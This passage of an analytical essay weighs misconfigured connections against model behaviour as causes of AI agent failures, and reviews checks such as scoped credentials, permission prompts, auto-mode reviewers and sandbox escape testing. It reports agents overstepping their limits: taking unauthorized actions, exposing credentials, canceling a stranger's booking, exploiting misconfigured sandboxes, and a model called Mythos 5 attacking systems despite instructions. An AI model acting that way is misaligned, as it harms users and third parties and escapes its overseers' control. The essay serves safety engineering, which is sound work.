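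A share of incidents is also not a share of harm. Suppose a company has the following failures, with invented figures:

| Kind of failure | Number per year | Cost of each | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connection | 6 | $1 million | $6 million |
| Ordinary model failure | 4 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Rare model failure | 1 in 50 years | $200 million | $4 million |

Wrong connections cause about 60% of the failures but only 43% of the average cost. A record of costs would probably not show this. If the rare failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, about 82% (0.98<sup>10</sup>) of ten-year records won't contain one, and in those records wrong connections will also seem to cause 60% of the cost.

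Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that new technology often removes frequent, minor failures but makes rare, more damaging ones possible. Because the new failures are rare, people may change the system several more times before one happens, which makes it hard to see what the technology contributed.

A defender of the argument can reply that the rare, costly failure could just as well be a wrong connection, such as a reversed reward in the training of a widely used model. In the example, that would raise wrong connections' share of the cost to 71%. This is correct, but it doesn't establish the first premise, because nobody can rank the two causes by harm without knowing which produces the costliest failures.

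### Connections that nobody installed

AI agents reach databases through the same addresses, passwords and permissions as ordinary programs, so the old mistakes can recur. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) sorts 22 incidents in one working agent system into five classes. In one class, the program's logic was correct but the computer it ran on behaved differently from the developers' test machine, and the failures went unnoticed for hours to weeks. Four more incidents happened because code wrongly assumed a particular set-up or form of input. Any conventional system could have had these problems. In another four incidents, which are less familiar, a language model turned corrupted input into confident false statements.

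The second premise is weaker when agents choose their own connections. *SNARE* (2026) describes a test in which four coding agents had to move an old database to a new layout. All four exposed live credentials, although they could have done the job by referencing them through environment variables. Overall, 19.51% of the harmless tasks in the study led to unauthorized actions. The researchers designed the scenarios to elicit this behavior, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary work.

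Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when an instruction doesn't identify the target. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do, while the environment and the correct action stayed the same. The agents ran commands without asking anyone to confirm them.

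Agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one", were the main source of wrong-target actions. These rates are high partly because 30 of the 32 versions left the action or the target at least partly unclear. But the experiment shows that an agent can act on the wrong target even when every installed connection is correct, so a check at installation would not have found a fault.

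Instructions that an agent loads during a task can also change its connections. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines failures caused by "skills", packages of guidance for particular kinds of work. In eight cases (6.4%), a skill led the agent to change its working directory, software versions or other settings. The agent then checked its work in a different environment from the one where the work had to run.

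A defender of the argument can answer that people still decide which networks, keys and tools an agent can reach. An agent can't delete data with a key that lacks delete permission, no matter when or why it picks up the key. This seems right, but builders then have to check every connection the agent could make. A thermostat has one sensor connection, while an agent that can read 10 keys, each opening 5 databases, has 50 possible database connections.

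Builders can also misjudge what a system can access. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a personal assistant asked to book gym classes. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce the limits it displayed to people. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, the agent canceled someone else's reservation.

### Meeting a specification

An accident at a chemical reactor in England, described by Leveson in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, illustrates the third premise. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst, when it had only begun to increase the cooling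 water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

Every part of the reactor worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, goes further and argues that most software-related losses today come from errors in the requirements. On this view, blaming the software would leave those errors uncorrected.

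But a component can contribute to harm without being at fault. Mythos 5 had passed Anthropic's tests, yet most of the models that Anthropic put in its place attacked less often, so it contributed to the harm without breaking any requirement. The third premise is therefore true only of fault, but the argument needs it to be true of causation.

A specification for a capable agent might also require it to notice when something is wrong and stop. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes the danger of "literal-minded" automation, which acts correctly for the situation in its model of the world when the actual situation is different. People expect a human assistant to notice such a mismatch and stop, and they may reasonably expect the same of an agent that can read documentation and ask questions, though they don't expect a thermostat to work out that its sensor is in a corridor.

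People disagree about when an agent should stop. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 situations. All three agreed on only 79, they split two to one on 70, and they had no majority on the other seven. "Ask when appropriate" is therefore too vague as a specification, although a rule such as "never delete a volume without asking" would be clear enough.

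Some mismatches also give no sign that anything is wrong. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports four such faults in its own sandbox, found during pilot runs. If an agent misspelled a field name in a query, the sandbox ignored the field and returned the entire database, and the agent proceeded as if the data had been filtered. Another fault returned the same plausible figures for every investment portfolio. The team had to invalidate six runs and discard 45 more. A better model might have avoided the spelling mistake, but it would have had little chance of recognizing the false figures.

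### Whether agents notice a mismatch

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on whether agents notice when they should not proceed, in *AgentAbstain*. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

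The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They did worst when sources conflicted, as when a file's label gave its version as 2024 but the official registry listed 2025, and handled an average of 28% of those pairs correctly. This category is the most like a wrong connection, because the evidence of a wrong target is often two records that disagree.

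In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. When agents failed to stop in these tasks, 74% of the time they had already received a tool result containing the sign. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

High stakes made little difference to whether models stopped or acted. Liu and colleagues found that models stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only required a report. Ji and colleagues found that signs of a large potential impact barely reduced how often coding agents acted.

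Agents are also less cautious in practice than their answers suggest. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what they would do, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often during the tasks than its answers had indicated. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a questionnaire is evidently a poor way to find out whether an agent will stop and ask.

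These results don't necessarily favor work on connections, because models can improve too. Across successive generations, Claude models became 13 percentage points better at stopping when they should, and Gemini models 22 points better. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. A given model's success at a task was almost unrelated to whether it stopped correctly in the other half of the pair, with an average correlation of −0.10. General ability therefore doesn't seem to produce restraint, though training aimed at restraint may. Anthropic's simulations fit this interpretation, since Mythos 5 took severe actions in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. Liu and colleagues tested none of today's best models, so current agents may notice more.

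More capable models could also do more damage before anyone intervenes, much as a stronger controller with a reversed connection fails faster. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues ran a simulated investment fund and used critical emails and news stories to try to push agents off their assigned goal. The best agent, based on the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). An agent that pursued the wrong target as persistently could do harm for just as long. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents faced pressure to abandon a legitimate goal and never saw evidence that it was a mistake.

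### What a unit of effort achieves

The best argument that connections matter more than models is that changes outside the model can be easy and effective. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways of telling software where to apply an edit to a program's code. When the edit named a function, the software changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time. When the edit gave line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, the software corrupted 99.1% of files. When formats that quoted the text to be replaced failed, they produced an error instead of silently changing the wrong part of the file. Switching to these formats removes most of the danger without improving the model.

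Althoubi also built an automatic check that caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The check is less relevant here because a command that wipes the live database is usually valid.

Clear instructions can also help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that Claude Code took no unauthorized actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do. When they removed that statement, it took unauthorized actions in 17.1% of the same scenarios. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written rules made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Writing such a rule takes almost no effort, but someone has to foresee the situation it covers.

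None of this establishes that work on connections is better in general. Take the earlier formula, in which a dangerous connection exists in a share p of runs and the agent misuses it in a share q of those. If each misuse costs L, the average harm per run is

p × q × L

Halving p reduces the harm by the same amount as halving q, so the better investment is whichever is cheaper to halve. The number of past failures that investigators attributed to each cause doesn't measure that cost.

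The number of systems that need fixing also matters. If 1,000 companies have each left a key with broad permissions where an agent can find it, one improved model could halve the harm at all of them, while fixing the permissions would take 1,000 separate repairs. But a hosting company could also protect them all at once by changing its default permissions, as Replit did when it began separating development and live databases automatically.

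The argument that connections matter more than models is strongest when every available model would fail in the same way, as with the sandbox's identical portfolio figures. Changing the model then leaves q close to 1, so only reducing p or L helps. But when an agent chooses the wrong target from among things it needs access to, p is difficult to reduce, and a better model may be the only practical remedy.

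### Accidents without a single cause

Some safety researchers would reject the question. Cook, a physician, argues that complex systems have many layers of defense, so a catastrophe requires several small failures to coincide, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. On this view, calling one of them the root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific rather than a technical understanding of the accident. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the same view to web outages, which supply much of the evidence for the first premise.

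The explanation given for an accident depends very much on the investigator, as the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, shows. The pilot wanted to fly toward a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, as the chart suggested. In the computer's database, "R" meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for this step, including a pilot who didn't verify the course, a chart and a database that used different names, poor feedback from the computer, inadequate training, and the lack of an international standard.

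The swap test gives a clear result for Cali, because any flight computer built to the same specification would have flown toward the beacon it was given. But "wrong connection" fits all seven explanations, and each points to a different remedy.

Leveson uses the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, to raise a more serious problem. A worker left out a safety disk while washing pipes, which triggered the release of gas. Over years of cost cutting, the plant had already reduced maintenance and staff and shut off the refrigeration. Leveson argues that if the disk had been in place, something else would have triggered an accident. If so, correcting the immediate fault prevents one accident without making the plant much safer.

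In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, Dekker objects to counting errors at all. In one study, psychologists and air traffic controllers watched the same control room and recorded very few of the same errors. The controllers doing the work then explained that some of these "errors" were deliberate strategies. The paper's title comes from a deliberately absurd calculation, in which dividing accidental deaths by the number of people in each group makes American doctors about 7,500 times as dangerous as gun owners.

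Dekker's skepticism goes too far for physical misconnections, because whether a sensor on a Proton rocket is upside down doesn't depend on who examines it. The skepticism is more persuasive about a model's conduct, since Pochampally's three students often disagreed about whether an agent should have asked first.

If these critics are right, "wrong connections cause 30% of severe failures" is a poor claim, because it implies that other causes account for the remaining 70%. It would still make sense to count the failures that wrong connections contributed to. In the 14 AI incidents, which can't be used to estimate a rate, a wrong connection contributed to ten and the model's behavior to nine. The counts add up to more than 14 because some incidents involved both, and a higher count for one doesn't imply a lower count for the other.

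A claim about prevention is also defensible if it compares whole groups of systems. Suppose a group of companies has ten severe failures a year, six of which involve a wrong connection, and new checks prevent five of those six. If the systems are otherwise sound, the total falls to five. If they are as fragile as the Bhopal plant was, other triggers might cause four new failures, so the total would fall only to nine. The accident reports from before the checks would look the same in both cases, so only a comparison of companies with and without the checks could distinguish them. Nobody appears to have made that comparison for wrong connections.

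Leveson would judge risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety limits rather than by how often its parts fail. For an agent, this means asking what would stop a deletion sent to the wrong address. That question is more useful to a designer than a count of past causes, particularly when the worst failures are too rare to appear in the records. But the claim that one set of controls is stronger than another is a prediction that it will prevent more harm, and testing that prediction still requires counting failures.

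## Checks before an agent is connected

Engineers can look for a wrong connection before an agent does any work. Most of the methods with measured results come from ordinary software, where companies have long checked settings before using them. Suppose the settings file for a test database contains the live database's address by mistake. A useful check has to detect this even though the address is real, the server is running and the password works.

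### Rules on format and range

The simplest check limits the format and range of a value. For example, a port must be a whole number from 0 to 65,535, and each of the four parts of an IP address must be between 0 and 255. These rules can catch typing errors, but they can't detect that an agent was given the live database's address instead of the test database's, because both addresses have the same format.

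A valid setting can also do damage because of something outside the settings file. In *Who is in Charge here?*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 705 settings, a random fifth of those in the default configuration files of ten large programs. Only 33.6% affected the program through their own value alone. The program compared or combined the rest with constants in its code or with quantities that change as it runs, such as the workload. In one case, the database HBase had a valid default limit of 1 MB on a certain piece of data. When a server that managed a very large number of data regions had to recover, the data exceeded the limit and the cluster crashed. Raising the limit would only have postponed the crash until the workload grew again.

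The rule checks only the value, so it misses a wrong address just as it missed the HBase limit, which was a tuning mistake. A company can improve the check by writing down what it intended. For example, a rule could require every address in a test settings file to come from a list of test servers. That would catch the live address, as long as someone keeps the list correct.

### Trying a setting before the program needs it

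Xu and colleagues built a tool called PCHECK to catch latent errors, which are those a system misses at startup. PCHECK finds the code that will eventually use a setting and runs a copy of that code at startup. The copy must not change anything, so PCHECK replaces risky operations with harmless ones. For example, it checks a file's type and permissions instead of reading or writing the file, and checks that an address can be reached instead of sending data to it. If the copy fails, PCHECK reports the setting.

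PCHECK caught 44 of 58 real latent errors (76%). It found all 20 format, type or range errors, 14 of 19 wrong file paths and 10 of the 19 other errors. Xu and colleagues also ran it on 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, where it reported 282 true errors and three false alarms. Two-thirds of the true errors depended on the machine, such as a path that did not exist on it, so checking the format could not have found them. The checks added less than a second to startup.

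Liu and colleagues found 165 cases in which a setting named a nonexistent file, address or port, and PCHECK would probably have caught many of them. But a reachability check shows only that something responds at an address, so it would also pass a setting that pointed to the live database instead of the test server. If the test server is switched off, the check will reject its address while still accepting the live database's.

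### Testing the program with its production settings

Large software projects have thousands of automated tests, which normally run with settings chosen for testing. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reran such tests with the configuration values a company is about to deploy. This can reveal problems that are missed when each value is checked alone. In HBase, for instance, one program for writing a log and another for reading it were both valid choices, but a test that used both failed because the reader could not read what the writer had written.

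The team tried the method on 64 real failures in five systems. The tests caught 51 without manual changes and 62 after the researchers edited some of the tests. The second figure probably overstates how well the method would catch new errors, because the researchers knew which settings had caused the failures when they edited the tests. In a larger trial without edits, the tests missed 300 of 1,055 errors that the team had deliberately introduced. In three-quarters of the misses, either no test triggered the harmful effect or no test checked for it.

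The method is particularly weak at checking connections. Test code often overwrites settings that describe the environment, so the production values are never tested. The researchers looked at 44 such settings, and simple edits let the tests check only 18 of them. A test that writes a row and reads it back will also pass on the live database, even if the developer meant a different one, and a test that empties a table there would cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend an isolated environment, but a test run there can't show which real server would have received the command.

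### Language models as validators

Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models*, gave models a settings file, a few worked examples and relevant pieces of the program's code, and asked for mistakes. Their tool, Ciri, repeats the question and keeps the most common answer. They tested it on the 51 misconfigurations among Sun and colleagues' 64 failures (the other 13 were software bugs), which allows a direct comparison:

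| Method | Caught, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| PCHECK | 41 at most |
| Tests with production settings, unedited | 41 |
| Tests with production settings, some edited | 51 |
| Ciri with Claude 3 Opus | 45 |

Ciri took about a minute or less per file, while the tests took between 20 minutes and almost four hours. It was good at catching mistakes of format and range but poor at catching errors in settings that depended on one another or on the program's version. Three of the six errors it missed involved the environment.

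These models are long out of date, and current ones probably handle dependencies much better. But no model can detect from the address alone that the developer meant a different database. To do that, it needs the same information that a written rule would need, such as a list of test servers or a statement of what the file is for.

More recently, *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) reported similar results after testing a language model on configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The model found many more misconfigurations than rule-based tools did, but it was inconsistent on ConfigMap and Secret objects, whose effect often depends on the rest of the deployment. Programs commonly get their database addresses and passwords from these objects, so the model was unreliable in a place where wiring errors are likely.

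False alarms can also be common. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examined 100 instruction files for coding agents and found at least one flaw in 91. A language model flagged 28 cases of conflicting instructions, but one of the researchers checked them and found that 12 were false alarms.

### Comparing access before and after a change

Another approach is to show people what a change would allow and let them judge whether they meant it. In *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) make a temporary copy of a web application that can read the real data but not alter it. They send the same requests under the old and new settings, then list every request whose outcome changed.

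In one case, an administrator added copies of a website's database and a rule to keep the public from downloading them. The rule blocked file names ending in ".sql" but not ".sql.gz". The comparison showed that strangers could now download the compressed copy, which included administrators' account details. Across 193 public configurations, the method found 168 new vulnerabilities. The maintainers had confirmed 54 and fixed 44.

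The team also introduced changes into five deployed systems, including Wikipedia. Trying every combination of user, object and action revealed all the effects of these changes, but replaying past requests revealed at most 80% of them. The difference matters for agents because a log of past requests won't include a destructive request that nobody has made.

The same comparison could be useful for an agent's keys. At PocketOS, a line showing that a token for web domains could also delete the live volume would have been hard to overlook. But the token was too broad from the start, so it would have had to be compared with no access at all rather than with an earlier token.

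Someone also has to read the list. At Meta, engineers and automated systems together make several sets of configuration changes per second at peak, according to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. No staff could review a list for every change, so a company of that size would have to decide in advance which new kinds of access should stop one.

### Tool descriptions and permissions

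An agent picks a tool by reading its description and normally can't see the code behind it, so a false description can lead a working agent to use the wrong tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the corresponding code and found that 9.93% did not match. The most common mismatch was a description of functions that the code lacked. A more dangerous mismatch would be a tool that is described as searching for a file but deletes it.

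The checker asks a language model whether the description fits the code, separately asks it to look for inconsistencies, and has it settle any disagreement between the two answers. This reduces the model's tendency to agree with the way a question is worded, but the 9.93% still includes the model's mistakes. A small share of servers accounted for most of the mismatches, so an agent's risk depends heavily on which servers it uses.

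An accurate description doesn't guarantee a correct connection. "Empties the orders table in the configured database" is true whichever database the settings name.

Other checks examine what a tool can do. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested a program that searches a server's code for risky operations and can also run the server in a sandbox and record its behavior. The sandbox flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers in the test. The code search flagged only two because it couldn't read the language the other seven were written in.

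The sandbox's perfect score may not mean that it detected the actual faults. Five of the nine servers had different vulnerabilities, including outdated packages in one case, yet all five received the same risk score of 60.7, possibly because of something else they had in common. The test also didn't measure false alarms, because all nine servers were vulnerable.

False alarms are a serious concern because excess permission is normal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed, so a check that reported every excess would flag nearly all of them. Leaving the excess in place is also risky. The same paper cites an experiment in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

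*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that builders must restrict access at several levels, including which tools an agent sees and which object, recipient or path each call may affect. For wiring errors, the useful limit is the one on objects. For example, permission to delete rows only in the test database protects the live database, while permission to delete rows without specifying a database does not.

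Leaving users to write an agent's permission rules may not work well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules written by users blocked less overreach than either alternative tested.

Approval can also lapse. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all host applications enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. If an update adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent gets it without anyone agreeing. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a requirement that would prevent silent changes to approved tools:

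def<sub>i</sub>(t) = def<sub>approved</sub>(t)

Whenever an agent calls a tool, the tool's definition must be identical to the one the user approved. Software could enforce this by comparing the two definitions before each call. But someone can change the database address behind the tool without changing its definition, and this comparison would not detect that.

### A harmless trial action

The most direct check is to use the connection for something harmless and see where the effect appears. For a test database, it could work like this:

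1. The agent's own tool writes a random code to a scratch table.
2. A separate program looks for the code in the test database, using an address that someone entered independently.
3. The program also confirms that the code has not appeared in the live database.
4. The program deletes the code.

The check only works if the two programs get the address from separate sources. If both read it from the same settings file, and that file points to the live database by mistake, both will connect to the live database, find the code there and report success.

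This check is like turning a control wheel and watching the ailerons. It would probably have caught the settings file behind the 87 deleted tables. To check inputs, engineers can place a recognizable record at the intended source and confirm that the system reads it. In 2011, such a record in Knight Capital's test data could have shown that a trading desk was still using the data for prices.

If a script picks up the live address in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a single trial at installation will almost certainly miss it. A trial at the start of every run, using the run's own connection, would catch it each time. No trial beforehand would have helped PocketOS, because its agent found the key partway through the task.

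*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a related procedure for files that set up cloud services. The procedure checks the file's format, then checks the file against the cloud provider's rules, and finally deploys the services, because a file that passes the earlier checks can still fail in use. However, a deployment can succeed in the wrong account, so someone has to check that the new service appears in the account where it belongs.

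### Known answers for a reward path

Engineers can test a training signal by sending through outputs whose ranking they already know and checking that the better output gets the higher reward. They have to read the reward at the point where the learning algorithm receives it. In OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment, the reward model worked correctly but a later step flipped the sign of its output, so testing the reward model alone would have missed the error.

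The correct reward in that experiment was r − β log(π/ρ), the rating minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Before training, the model is identical to the original, so log(π/ρ) is 0 and there is no penalty. With the invented ratings used earlier, a cheerful text should therefore earn +1 and a sexually explicit one −4. If the rating is reversed, they earn −1 and +4 instead, and a test for the correct values fails before training starts.

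But the penalty is zero at the start, so engineers can't use this pair to check whether it has the right sign. They need a second pair with equal ratings and different drift. For example, they could take two neutral texts, both rated 0, and supply made-up probabilities that make the model 7.4 times as likely as the original to write one of them. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the penalty for that text is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

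| Pair (the first text should score higher) | Correct signs | Whole reward flipped | Both flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, explicit | +1, −4 | −1, +4 | −1, +4 |
| Neutral without drift, neutral with drift | 0, −1 | 0, +1 | 0, −1 |

The double flip that ruined the real run fails the first test and passes the second. A bug that reversed only the penalty would pass the first test and fail the second, so both are necessary. Someone introduced the double flip while reorganizing the code, which suggests running both tests after every change.

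A grader doesn't have to be very accurate for this check to work. If it ranks a good text above a bad one 90% of the time and engineers test it on 20 pairs, they should see about 18 in the right order, or about 2 if the sign is reversed. The chance that a correctly connected grader gets 10 or fewer right is about 7 in a million.

Some reward services already check the order of scores for a different purpose. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that runs a reward model with rounded numbers and can prove it ran the model as declared. The service accepts a configuration only if pairwise agreement is at least 0.97 and score errors are small. A reversed sign would bring agreement close to zero. One configuration failed because its scores were too far off, even though agreement on the retained settings never fell below 93.5%.

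That example shows why checking only the order of the rewards isn't enough. If a mistake in units multiplied every rating by 10, the cheerful text would still score higher than the explicit one, but the penalty for drifting would have only a tenth of its intended weight relative to the ratings. Engineers should also compare the size of the rewards with expected values. The order test would also miss a grader that reads the model's reasoning, since good answers could still score higher than bad ones. To find that leak, engineers need the check described earlier, which alters only the reasoning.

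### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Besides monitoring during the run, evaluators should:

- run tests by default in a sandbox that can reach nothing outside except the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation
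- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision, stopping to report if it succeeds
- confirm that the task can be solved
- state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt
- write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access")

Anthropic said it follows these practices internally and has resumed outside cyber evaluations under them. It has not reported testing whether they work, but its own incidents provide some evidence.

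Verifying isolation has the strongest case, because none of Anthropic's four incidents could have reached a real company from a sealed network. The problem may also be fairly common. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had made use of various misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. A good check has to test several routes out, because one that only tries to open a web page could miss a path left open for downloading software.

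Asking the model to escape can also reveal weaknesses that checking the settings would miss, such as the unknown vulnerability that OpenAI's agents exploited. A few failed attempts are only weak evidence that the model can't escape. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out in each run, 20 trial attempts have only a 2% chance of revealing it, but an evaluation of 2,000 runs has an 86% chance of at least one escape. Anthropic therefore advises testing at length before a large evaluation.

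Checking beforehand that a task can be solved makes sense, because models often look beyond the permitted targets when they are stuck. But this check would have missed two of the known cases, in which the target became unreachable during the run. A working command that lets the agent give up would cover such cases better.

The restart experiments showed that clear limits help a great deal, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after being told not to, so instructions can't replace a sealed network.

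The advice on wording addresses the case where someone leaves the network open by mistake. A claim that there is no internet would then be false and mislead the model, but an instruction not to use the internet would still be correct. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the two wordings, though it could make one by restarting the same transcripts with only that sentence changed.

### Shared standards

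Anthropic's practices bind only its testing partners, and only for cyber evaluations. MCP applies much more widely because so many agents use it to connect to tools. It specifies how a server presents a tool's name, inputs and description, but Shi and colleagues point out that it has no built-in way to verify that the description is true. They recommend that registries check the descriptions before listing an MCP server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says there are no agreed criteria for judging limits on an agent's access. It proposes measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

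Anthropic has also given some laboratories and manufacturers a research preview of a Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. Such a standard could require testing that every motor and valve moves in the right direction before an agent controls it, since a reversed connection can do the same damage as one in a rocket.

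## Checks while an agent is running

If nobody notices a wrong connection before an agent starts work, ordinary engineering safeguards can still prevent the error, reveal it or limit the damage. Several of these safeguards were missing when agents deleted live databases in 2025 and 2026.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to clear a shop's test database, which holds made-up orders. The agent connects using a setting called TEST_DATABASE_URL. A week earlier, someone mistakenly pasted in the server address, user name and password for the live database, which holds 200,000 real orders. The agent writes a correct command to empty the orders table and sends it.

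### Limited credentials

The agent has to log in first, so separate keys for test and live systems can prevent it from connecting to the wrong one. They don't help here because the connection string also contains the live password.

Separate keys for the test and live databases work only if the key and the address come from different places. For example, a company could run a service that gives the agent a key for its task, valid only on the test database, whatever address is in the settings file. If that address pointed to the live database, the server would reject the key, and the failed login would reveal the mistake.

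Short-lived passwords also help, because if live passwords expire after an hour, one that someone pasted a week ago no longer works. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens. According to Abdelwahab, the user picks which projects the tool can reach, and no token stays on the computer for an agent to find.

Permissions should also name particular objects, as explained earlier. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested permission systems on actions that a task didn't need, such as paying the wrong account, and measured how many they allowed, giving more weight to harmful ones. A simple list of permitted tools allowed 36% of the weighted total. A list that also fixed the exact account, file or recipient allowed 0.2%, but the researchers wrote it using the benchmark's answers, which no real system would have.

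The server or other software has to enforce limits on what an agent may do. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) placed a filter between coding agents and a simulated service. Agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps. These steps produced 11 forbidden requests, and the filter blocked them all. Without the filter, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Agents made two of the five attempts with a written rules file and three without it, too few to tell whether the file helped.

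### Prompts that name the object

Once the agent has logged in, a confirmation prompt can reveal the mistake before any data is deleted. But if the prompt showed only the command, the developer would see the name TEST_DATABASE_URL and be falsely reassured. A better prompt would include identifying details retrieved from the server: "Delete 200,000 rows from orders on shop-live? The last order arrived 40 seconds ago."

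*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action.

According to Madden, Prisma's new version stops before destroying data and lists the operations that would destroy it. The option to proceed covers only those operations, whereas the old option allowed any data loss. But a list of tables may look the same for the test and live databases, so the prompt still has to show which server would be affected.

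Prisma also stores a marker in each database recording the version of its structure, and won't run a change planned for a different version. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string, but the protection is only partial because developers often give the test and live databases the same structure on purpose. A marker that read "live" would be more useful. The program that clears test data could check it after connecting and stop, even if nobody had noticed the mistake. Someone would have to correct the marker whenever they copied one database over the other.

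### How often people read the prompts

A permission prompt helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same article gives stronger evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

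The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts, but the result is too large to dismiss for that reason. The shop's developer would find the danger harder to spot, because a command to clear "the test database" doesn't look dangerous.

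People also seem to get less careful when reviewing agents' finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The agents may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

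A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval by users contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't show a command's effects contributed to 31.

### Automatic permission checks

A second model, rather than a person, can approve or block an agent's commands. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Like a prompt asking a person for approval, this check prevents harm only if the reviewer recognizes the error.

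Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results from an earlier version on its employees' real work. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

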